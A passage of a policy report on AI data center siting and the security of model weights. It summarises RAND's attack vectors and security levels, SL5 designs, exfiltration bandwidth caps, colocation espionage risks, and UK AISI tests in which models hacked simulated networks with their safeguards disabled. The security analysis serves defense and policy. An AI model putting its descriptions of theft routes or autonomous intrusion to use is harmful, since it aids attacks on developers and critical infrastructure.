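This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 130 gigawatts cover the whole world, including data centers that companies would put abroad anyway to be near their customers. The access claim is mainly about frontier systems, and Fist and Datta expected only a handful of companies to run clusters big enough to train them. Thirty gigawatts would supply six clusters of 5 gigawatts each. Factories, homes and electric cars will compete for that power, and much of it will come from wind and solar, which don't run around the clock. Even so, frontier training could stay in the United States while most of the world's AI runs elsewhere.

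The premise also depends on how quickly other countries can supply power. A ten-year wait for a transmission line drives clusters abroad only if a company can get power sooner elsewhere. Brookings ranks the United States among the fastest countries in time to power, which is how long it takes to secure electricity for a site, including any wait for a grid connection. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, though it calls the lead fragile. If companies would have built in the United States anyway, faster permits don't change which country the model weights are kept in.

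### What changes at the border

Fist and Datta gave two reasons why theft should be harder in the United States. American intelligence agencies have more money, more expertise and more power to deter attackers than their counterparts elsewhere, and they have the authority to respond to attacks on assets inside the country. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that model weights would probably be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Another expert in the same article said the US would have less intelligence there to help it investigate and prevent theft.

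Coercion is a different danger. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. Buchanan and Collins warned that a host country unhappy with American behavior could punish Washington "with the flick of a switch". This danger is mostly relevant to the separate claim about dependence on foreign infrastructure. It affects adversaries' access only if the host forces a company to hand over weights or let someone else use them.

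Diversion is a more direct risk. A host could smuggle chips to China, rent them to Chinese companies without moving them, or train models on them and send China the results. American companies might never find out.

All of this is plausible for the Gulf, which the experts in Transformer were discussing, but "abroad" also includes Norway and Japan. Brookings expects the risks to vary with the host country's alignment with the United States, the company operating the site and what the cluster is used for. The advocates don't measure how much safer Texas is than an allied country with the same operator and guards, and the difference could be small.

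Fist and Datta themselves described a weakness in the premise about American agencies. They listed attacks on American AI companies, including a hacker's theft of design information from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and a former Google engineer's alleged theft of AI secrets for two Chinese firms, for which prosecutors charged him in 2024. They judged AI developers and data center operators "ill-equipped" to stop sophisticated adversaries, and wanted new clusters to reach SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels. The agencies may well be able to protect a cluster, but the argument also depends on their doing so and on the company letting them.

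According to the institute, the government is much less likely to have a meaningful say in how companies develop the most powerful models, or in who gets to use them, if training happens elsewhere. Here too, American jurisdiction makes oversight possible but doesn't legally require it, and most of the arrangements in force in 2026 are voluntary.

### Two versions of the argument

These statements contain two arguments. The first is that location itself makes a cluster more secure. On this view, a cluster in Texas is safer than an identical one in Abu Dhabi because it is protected by American courts, police and intelligence agencies. Fist and Datta took this view when they wrote that AI data centers in the United States "will be more secure than their foreign counterparts". If they are right, the government should get as much as possible built at home, as fast as possible.

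In the other version, location gives the government leverage. A company that builds in the United States needs permits and power, and perhaps land or a loan. In return, the government can demand strong security, which then protects the cluster. Biden included this idea in his order as well, writing in its statement of policy, in the Federal Register, that national security would also require safeguards for the laboratories where powerful AI is "developed, stored, and used". The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, still favored the approach in May 2026, recommending that the government keep supporting construction at home and write basic safety and security conditions into its approvals (CNAS 2026).

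Buchanan and Collins proposed a looser exchange. The government would help companies with energy and defense against spies, and the companies would help the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI. They wanted stringent security standards for companies that work directly with the government on national security, but not as a condition of getting a permit.

The two versions lead to opposite judgments of a government that speeds up permits and asks for nothing in return. If location alone provides protection, every extra cluster that stays in the country is a gain. If leverage is what matters, the government has given up its best chance to set conditions, because a company has little reason to accept new ones once its data center is running. Trump's Executive Order 14318, which has no terms on model weights, makes sense only under the first version.

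The leverage version is weaker than it looks because the United States also has leverage abroad. A data center in the UAE needs American chips, which require an export license, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have used that requirement to impose security conditions on foreign sites. A company building on private land in Ohio, with its own gas turbines, might need less from Washington than one building in Abu Dhabi. The case for American soil then has to rest on enforcement. Federal inspectors can enter a building in Ohio with a court order, but in Abu Dhabi they need the host's cooperation.

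### Special Compute Zones and the market failure

Fist and Datta turned the leverage version of the argument into a plan for "Special Compute Zones", regions of the United States where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time. Together the zones might eventually reach tens or even hundreds of gigawatts. The government could choose places with good prospects for power, such as federal land, existing nuclear plants, retiring coal plants and areas suited to geothermal energy.

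The government would mainly help by speeding up construction. Fist and Datta wanted it to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct parts of the economy for national defense, to move data centers to the front of the queue for gas turbines and transformers. Loans under the same act would help pay for new kinds of power plants, whose costs and delays are too unpredictable for most banks to finance. The act might also let agencies shorten or skip environmental reviews. A White House "czar" would coordinate the work.

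In return, companies would have to protect their clusters against the most capable foreign states. They would start by meeting strict existing standards, such as the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. Fist and Datta admitted that no existing standard fully fits AI data centers, so they also wanted agencies to help directly by staging mock attacks, vetting staff and tracking equipment on its way to the site. They pointed to the CHIPS Act as a precedent. Chipmakers that took its subsidies had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department could take the money back if they broke the terms.

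The Carnegie model gives a rough idea of how much security this exchange could buy. If a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site $500 million, it would cost a 5-gigawatt site around $25 billion, assuming losses grow in proportion to size. A company that got its power a year early could spend several billion dollars on security and still gain from the exchange. But the government would first have to provide that power early, which is the hard part.

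Fist and Datta want conditions attached because they think the market provides too little security. When a spy steals a model, the developer loses some business, but the public is harmed if a foreign military then uses the model against the United States. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two equally advanced companies could each harden their data centers, but doing so would delay them by six months. Each might prefer that both do it, since neither would then gain on the other. But a company that did it alone would fall six months behind and might lose customers and investors, so neither wants to go first. A zone would offset the delay by giving a company that accepts the security terms earlier access to power. Private companies also know less about the best state hackers than the intelligence agencies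 do, and the zones would address that gap.

The remedy works only as long as the zone saves more time than the security measures take. It also doesn't reach companies that can find power on their own. Elon Musk's xAI had already opened a data center in Tennessee using about 14 on-site gas turbines, and a competitor like that could skip both the zone and its conditions. A legal minimum for security at every frontier cluster would cover these companies too, but it would slow everyone down, which supporters of a rapid buildout want to avoid.

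Fist and Datta's playbook came out after Biden's order, in which they found three faults. They argued that the order had no full plan for speeding up permits or easing the equipment shortage, that it insisted on clean energy when gas was the realistic choice for the next few years, and that its security terms were too weak to keep adversaries from stealing critical technology. Biden had left the choice of security standards to NIST and the AI Safety Institute, whereas the playbook named the standards and gave the intelligence agencies a regular role in testing. Fist and Datta asked Trump for a new order to fix all three faults. Executive Order 14318 did much to fix the first two but made the security problem worse.

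### Seven ways to get a powerful system

An adversary can get a powerful AI system without stealing one. The table lists seven routes and what the argument implies for each if a company builds a cluster in the United States instead of abroad.

| Route | Predicted effect of building at home |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Fewer attempts and fewer successes, provided that no easier copy remains abroad |
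| Compulsion by a host state | No foreign host has legal power over the site |
| Diversion of chips | Less likely, because the chips never reach a host that could pass them on |
| Rental of chips | Easier for US agencies to monitor, but still possible from another country |
| Use or distillation of a served model | No change, because customers connect over a network |
| Download of open weights | No change, because anyone can already have them |
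| Independent development | No direct change, but slower if the adversary gets fewer diverted chips or stolen secrets |

Location makes the clearest difference when the host government is the threat or can't be trusted to guard the chips. That is a good reason to be careful about sites in the Gulf, but a weaker one for sites in Norway. For a model that anyone can rent or download, the argument gives no reason to prefer one country to another.

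### Objections and replies

One objection is that the policy could give adversaries more to steal. Faster permits put the same weights in a safer place if they bring home a cluster that would have gone to the Gulf. But if the cluster would have been built in the United States anyway, they just help an American company build a more powerful model sooner, perhaps with the same weak security. Fist and Datta come close to saying this when they write that building at home "will count for little" if thieves can easily take the results. They propose making security a condition of the help, which answers the objection only for the leverage version.

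Strong security can also make it harder to hire researchers. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, objected to the playbook's plan for background checks. He argued that American laboratories need Chinese researchers, and that an FBI investigation of every new AI PhD would wreck the industry. Buchanan and Collins cite a finding that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. They still want the government to help companies vet foreign talent, and Schneider allowed that there was some middle ground. The playbook proposes screening only people with access to sensitive hardware or data at the most advanced sites, but that could still include many of the researchers Schneider worried about.

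A more basic objection is that protecting a model's weights does not necessarily deny an adversary the capability. Even without stealing any American models, China could build, download or distill one that is nearly as good. The reply is that theft is an especially good bargain, because a thief avoids the cost of training and, Fist and Datta argue, needs only a modest investment to run the stolen model. According to Buchanan and Collins, stolen tricks for using compute more efficiently are worth even more to a country short of chips. Blocking theft would push China onto slower and more expensive routes. How much that matters depends on how far the best model it can get by those routes lags behind the one it failed to steal.

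"Eventually these models will likely get stolen," Fist told Schneider, but he thought it worth protecting American companies' newest models from immediate theft. He expected companies to use their most powerful models internally for a while before releasing them. They would want time to deal with the risk of misuse, they could use the models to speed up their own research, and they could sell customers a smaller model distilled from the large one. During that period, attackers would have fewer places to target. The company could use the head start for further AI research and better defenses against hackers.

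The argument for location is also strongest when only the developer's own researchers use the model. Such a model doesn't need to run near customers in Europe or the Gulf, so the company gives up little by keeping every copy in the United States. It gives up more once it sells the model around the world.

Delaying a theft is useful only if the company or the government uses the time. Fist and Datta estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to match a given model to a third of what it was, so a model that China steals a year late is less valuable to it. American companies keep their lead if they have built better models by then, but the delay gains only a year if progress has stalled or the stolen model is already good enough to design a weapon. Fist acknowledged "some hand-waving" in his theory. Schneider added that a large American lead could give China a reason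 to sabotage data centers instead of stealing from them.

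## Security studies: how far location protects model weights

Fist and Datta expected data centers in the United States to be more secure than foreign ones, but they did not measure the difference. Security researchers have mostly studied instead what it takes to keep a given kind of attacker from stealing model weights. Many of their findings apply to a data center in any country. The rest depend on who guards the site, who vets the staff and whose courts have jurisdiction, and these bear most directly on the access claim.

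### RAND's 38 attack vectors

Most of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six handled information security for national-security agencies, and the others came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The study concentrated on weights because someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

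*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. It includes a vector if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely one operation by a given class of attacker is to succeed with each vector. The ratings usually assume that the target is an average technology company with basic security.

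RAND groups the attack vectors into nine categories but does not sort them by location. The last column below adds that sorting, which is a judgment based on what each kind of attack involves.

| Kind of attack | Vectors | Does the cluster's location matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Little |
| Stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials | 4 | Little |
| Breaking the system that controls access | 4 | Little |
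| Going around the main defenses, for example through a less secure copy | 3 | Little |
| Attacks specific to AI, including distillation | 5 | Little |
| Compromising suppliers | 3 | Little, since sites in different countries share many suppliers |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | Somewhat, since the attacker may need to be nearby |
| Bribing, blackmailing or planting people | 5 | Somewhat, for people who work at the site |
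| Physical access, from a hidden device to a military takeover | 7 | A lot |

By this count, location makes little difference to 23 of the 38 vectors and a large difference to seven. These numbers don't measure how much protection an American location provides, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. If a company puts its cluster behind American guards but runs outdated software, a hacker overseas can still attack through the software.

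The experts' views also varied widely on attacks through break-ins, spies and suppliers, where location matters most, but were close together on ordinary hacking. The evidence most relevant to the access claim is therefore the least certain.

RAND makes one direct comparison between countries. It says companies have a "significantly harder time" securing weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. Most of the study assumes that a foreign state is working in secret, but such a service may not need to evade the guards, because it can give them orders. This supports the access claim where the host might take the weights itself or pass them to an adversary, but it gives no reason to move a cluster from Norway to Texas.

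### The five security levels

The study pairs each class of attacker with a security level, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
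| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The most capable states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A state that badly wants an American frontier model could make stealing it a top priority, so the access claim depends on SL5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies.

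The experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Location would matter little if either group is right. If SL3 is enough, a careful company can protect its weights in most countries, and if no system is enough, building in the United States won't protect them. Location matters most if the truth is somewhere in between, where a better-vetted guard or a quicker police response could prevent a theft.

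### Designs for the highest level

The first detailed attempt to specify SL5 came from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's preliminary draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

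In this design, a company keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network, where only approved, digitally signed code can run and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Much of the building has to meet the US government's construction rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence, which call for interlocking doors, no ordinary windows and shielding against stray radio signals. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

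The network can include distant offices and data centers if every site meets the requirements, but each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centers, which companies may need to do as training runs grow. SL5 could therefore favor whichever country can supply several gigawatts in one place.

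The main intended use is research inside an AI company, including research that AI models do themselves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers a different case, in which people outside the company need answers from a finished model. Its design divides the system into isolated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components work as intended.

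The researchers think organizations can build such a center today with proven technology. This conclusion is more optimistic than the 2024 verdict, but it applies to a narrower purpose. The center would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The researchers propose detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

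In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, Sella Nevo, lead researcher on the 2024 study, had asked the government to go much further. The essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, says that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. It calls for small government pilots, followed by full-scale SL5 data centers that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

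Even the common security standards for ordinary commercial clusters are new. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends writing one in stages, from current best practice up to protection against attacks by states. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examined the gaps in existing standards. In July, the government released a draft of NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which gives only basic recommendations.

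### Defenses that depend on the country

Staff vetting depends heavily on local law and on help from the host government. The draft SL5 standard sorts jobs into five tiers and would have companies imitate a government security clearance, using only sources that private employers may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to stop the best spies and write that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Nevo points to the American nuclear industry as a precedent for stricter screening. Washington could arrange such screening for technicians in Ohio but would need Emirati cooperation to do so in Abu Dhabi.

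However, moving the cluster changes only some of the people who can reach the weights. It changes the local workforce of guards, technicians and contractors, but many of the researchers who use the weights work in offices in places such as San Francisco, and would do so whether the chips were in Texas or the Gulf. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said in a talk on data center security that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert where the data centers are. She also said that AI companies depend on many staff who are not US citizens, and that the government's clearance process is too slow for the industry. Those problems would remain even if every American company brought its clusters home.

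Counterintelligence is also easier to provide at home. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to warn AI companies about particular threats, and the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems. These would include physical intrusions, which are easier to arrange where the agencies have legal authority. Trump's NSPM-11 offers willing companies some of this help. But RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

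Access to some security tools depends on having a government contract, not on a cluster's location. Thiergart and colleagues mention network encryption devices that the NSA certifies for government users and contractors, and the Trusted Foundry program, which supplies components from vetted manufacturers. A privately run cluster in Ohio would not have access to either without such a contract.

Location matters most clearly for jurisdiction and physical access. American police can respond to an alarm at a site in Ohio, but at a foreign site the host government decides who responds, and its officials may be the people the company needs to keep out.

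### Defenses that work anywhere

A software flaw is as dangerous in a Texas data center as in one in Abu Dhabi, and the same update fixes it in both places. Encryption also works the same way in any country, although a host government may be able to demand the keys from people within its reach.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during computation too. The hardware confines the decrypted weights to a protected area and lets their owner check remotely which software is running there before releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how an AI company could use it to answer requests while protecting both the customer's data and the model. If it worked perfectly, a company could run its model in a building whose owner it did not trust.

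RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and chipmakers don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. Even a company with the best chips therefore needs a secure building, so location still matters, though it would matter less if chips improved.

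### How fast the weights can leave

Weights have one natural defense, their size. The files for a frontier model run to terabytes. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize them and moving that much data in secret is difficult.

A thief could copy a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) overnight, in about 4.4 hours, over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 185 days. The company would have more time to notice the theft, and the model would be six months older by the time the thief had all of it.

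This kind of limit works best in hardware, because a hacker who controls the software still can't raise it. It caps the loss even if the company never detects the intruder, and it works equally well in any country.

A cap on outbound data is easier to impose where a company trains a model than where it serves customers. Researchers at a training site mostly need to send out test results and progress reports, and they can carry the finished weights to another site on an encrypted drive, under guard. A site that serves customers has to send out every answer. If it sends a billion replies a day, each about 2,000 characters long, the total is two terabytes a day, the size of the model itself. Sending that much takes an average of 185 megabits per second, and a lower cap would cut off customers.

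A thief who took over the whole line could copy the model in a day, but customers would stop getting replies and someone would soon investigate. If the company set the cap 10 percent above average traffic to allow for busy periods, a patient thief could use only the spare capacity and copy the whole model in ten days without slowing the average reply. The company could divide its customers among ten sites and give each site a lower cap, but it would then have ten copies of the model to guard.

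Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such limits depend on the model being much larger than the data that has to leave. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The difference between training and serving may explain part of the disagreement.

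A network cap also can't stop someone from carrying out a drive in a pocket. In that sense it makes location more important, because a thief who can't use the network has to break in or recruit insiders. The cap also does little to protect algorithmic insights, which are ideas that make training cheaper or models better. A companion study by RAND lists 44 attack vectors for these insights and treats them as harder to protect than weights. An engineer can remember a few lines of code wherever the cluster is, and Thiergart notes that an important secret may be no longer than that.

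### Shared buildings and Chinese equipment

Physical access is a particular problem when companies share a building. In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in the same data center and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers work this way and hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American AI company's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company that Chinese intelligence law requires to cooperate with the state.

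Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman worry more about tenants and technicians with legitimate access than about sophisticated hacking. Short-term contractors routinely replace servers, and one could install a spying device or an altered part. Flaws in shared software and management systems can also let one tenant see into another's systems.

They think tampering is "much easier overseas" because of weaker oversight and the absence of American rules. The market for data center space adds to the risk. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in data centers across Southeast Asia, where American companies are also looking for space. There are almost no vacancies, so tenants have little choice of building, and landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are.

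Shah and Feldman argue that a Chinese tenant could steal model weights this way, but they cite no case in which one did. Their argument applies less to the largest clusters, which often have one main user, than to smaller sites where a company runs models near its customers to answer their requests. A company can remove much of the risk, in Malaysia as well as in Virginia, by renting a whole building or insisting on separate, locked rooms. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to keep controlled weights on separate servers.

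The United States has legal powers at home that it lacks elsewhere. In 2024, the government closed a Chinese-owned data center in Wyoming, fearing that Beijing could use it to watch a nearby nuclear missile base. The Commerce Department can also ban adversaries' equipment from American data centers, and it drafted a rule restricting sales of Chinese equipment to them. The Trump administration shelved the draft in early 2026. According to Shah and Feldman, the administration wanted to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a confrontation over rare earths, minerals required for many electronics and largely controlled by China.

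That decision leaves one benefit of American jurisdiction unused. IAPS warns that AI data centers depend on some Chinese-made components, and that someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. A cluster in Texas with a compromised part from China may be in more danger than one in Japan without one. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States before the most dangerous models arrived, so companies would need other defenses.

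### How secure American developers are now

Outsiders have only rough estimates because the companies don't publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were well below the rest. She stressed that this was her own assessment. It is broadly consistent with RAND's companion study, according to which most frontier developers might already use the measures of the lower levels. If these estimates still hold, American companies can probably resist criminals but not a determined Chinese operation.

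Their public commitments in 2025 were modest as well. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had promised no specific security measures for similarly dangerous models. Both companies may since have done more than they promised.

More recent statements do little to settle the matter. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from 2026, describes monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and making it more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). These measures can stop a customer from misusing the model, but not someone who has copied the weights and is running them on other machines.

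In April, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission that many American AI developers were "relative upstarts" with little experience as targets of serious espionage (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He also thought they were becoming more attractive targets. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, so China could not try it as a customer. Lohn said the Chinese would "have to steal it" to learn what it could do.

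Lohn saw growing reasons for China to steal the most capable American AI systems, along with the thousands of undisclosed software flaws that American companies had used them to find. He did not think China wanted to steal everything, because it blocks American AI services at its border and its companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough.

The companies that rent out clusters can also be a weak point. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests them and published its verdict under the title *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. An AI company that rents from one relies on the neocloud's security as well as its own, even if both companies are American.

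American agencies can't help with a breach that nobody reports to them. After the 2023 theft from its internal messages, OpenAI concluded that the hacker had no connection to a foreign government and, according to IAPS, chose not to notify the authorities. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the hacker got no algorithms or training data. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but the intelligence agencies that are supposed to make American sites safer had no chance to check its conclusion.

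Lohn found few binding rules that would change this. He said that laws in California and New York require cyber defenses and incident reports only in general terms, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for much of the federal work, was short of staff. He wanted Congress to demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before helping them with power, money or permits. Executive Order 14318 did not adopt this leverage version of the argument for building at home.

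### The public record of theft

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. RAND counts one known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. No public evidence links either leak to a foreign government. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation rather than by stealing weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

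This record is weak evidence of how secure the clusters are. State hackers often stay hidden for years, and many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-funded attacks. The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that the defenses work, that nobody has tried hard enough, or that nobody has noticed. There are also too few cases to compare theft rates in the United States and abroad.

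The security levels rest on expert judgment, and the SL5 designs have not yet been tested against a real attacker. At least three of the experts RAND thanked in 2024 also contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Cheaper attacks everywhere

The estimates of what attackers can do may also be out of date, because AI models have become much better at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of AISI's small, weakly defended networks. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time.

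According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than its predecessor and no deliberately planted way in. The models found routes without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, for work that would otherwise need skilled and expensive people. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

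The test was easier than stealing from a well-run AI company because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In a separate test, the security company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on "hard" challenges was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for its predecessor, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

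Such abilities are also spreading beyond the companies that develop them first. AISI found in its Frontier AI Trends Report that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the best closed models had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly. If they do, an attacker could download a capable hacking model and run it without safeguards.

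Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and Lohn thought it unclear which side would gain more. He said that writing a fix is often easier than getting it installed, because some systems can't simply shut down for an update. If an AI company is slow to install fixes, attackers can exploit the flaws over the network without entering the country where the cluster stands.

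## Counts and models: where AI clusters get built, and whether federal policy moves them

Fist and Datta concluded in 2024 that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad, because the United States could not add power plants fast enough. If clusters were leaving on that scale, the American share of the world's AI computing should be falling. Counts up to 2025 show no such fall. But they don't show where companies would have built without federal help, and most of the federal effort is too recent to appear in them.

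### Counting clusters

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives the same American share but puts China's at 14 percent.

The count comes from a dataset that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and records of notable AI models for systems that could train large models on a single campus. A system qualified if, when it started running, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading cluster. They multiplied the number of chips at each site by the chip's advertised speed and totaled the results by country.

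The size of the American lead depends on the numerical precision used to measure it. AI chips can calculate at lower precision, using shorter numbers, and many newer chips are much faster when they do. In March 2025, the American clusters in the dataset had almost five times the performance of the Chinese ones with 16-bit numbers. At the lowest precision each chip supports, they had almost eight times as much, equivalent to 850,000 Nvidia H100s against 110,000. The lead is larger by this measure probably because fewer of the chips in China gain speed from shorter numbers.

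Coverage is a bigger problem. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster performance, because companies publish so little. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and it covers government machines better than private ones. Pilz and colleagues still think the national shares are roughly right, because they could check those shares against other data.

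The Chinese figures are the least reliable. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022 before dropping to 15 percent, and the researchers can't tell whether the peak was real. But even if the dataset included Chinese clusters only half as often as others, the United States would still be well ahead, with a share of about 65 percent to China's 26 percent.

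Newer counts by country are scarce. *Compute Power by Geography*, a recalculation of Epoch AI's data on the personal website Visuals for Humans, puts the United States at 77.6 percent and China at 10.8 percent. It is weak evidence of any change because it uses 482 clusters from the same incomplete dataset.

Chip production is a better guide to China's recent progress. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. China's clusters are therefore short of chips, while American companies mostly have trouble getting electricity.

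American allies had not taken over much of the construction by mid-2026 either. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than Anthropic's New Carlisle cluster in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI clusters publicly known to be operating.

The American lead also predates the policy, since the United States already had about 70 percent of the performance in the dataset in 2019. Governments then owned the largest AI machines, and companies owned less than 40 percent of the total, a share that rose to about 80 percent by 2025. Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead mainly to where those companies were based. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 68 percent of the world's cloud market in 2019, and American companies later trained 18 of the 25 largest AI models on record.

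### A model of the same data center in ten countries

A company choosing a site cares about what it would earn there compared with elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of this choice for ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The model covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. A large cloud company owns it and pays for it out of its own cash. The model estimates 12 years of income from computing and deducts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. A chip initially earns $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. The hourly price falls as the chip ages, and the company replaces the chip after four years. The model also adds the business's value at the end of the 12 years, set at eight times its average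 annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.

Income is the same in every country, so the differences come from costs and delays. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost of a current AI data center, according to Bank of America research that the paper cites. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labor in India save money only on the rest.

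The researchers calculate each country's time to power by averaging two cases. In the first, the data center runs on its own gas turbines or engines until it can connect to the grid, and in the second, it waits for the grid. They estimate that an American site would take 18 months to start running in the first case and 30 in the second, for an average of 24. The UAE is slightly faster at 22 months, while the United Kingdom takes 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42.

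By this estimate, an American site is worth about $10 billion, and a year's delay reduces its value by about $550 million. The same site would be worth 3.5 percent more in the UAE, which ranks first. The United States ranks second and Germany last.

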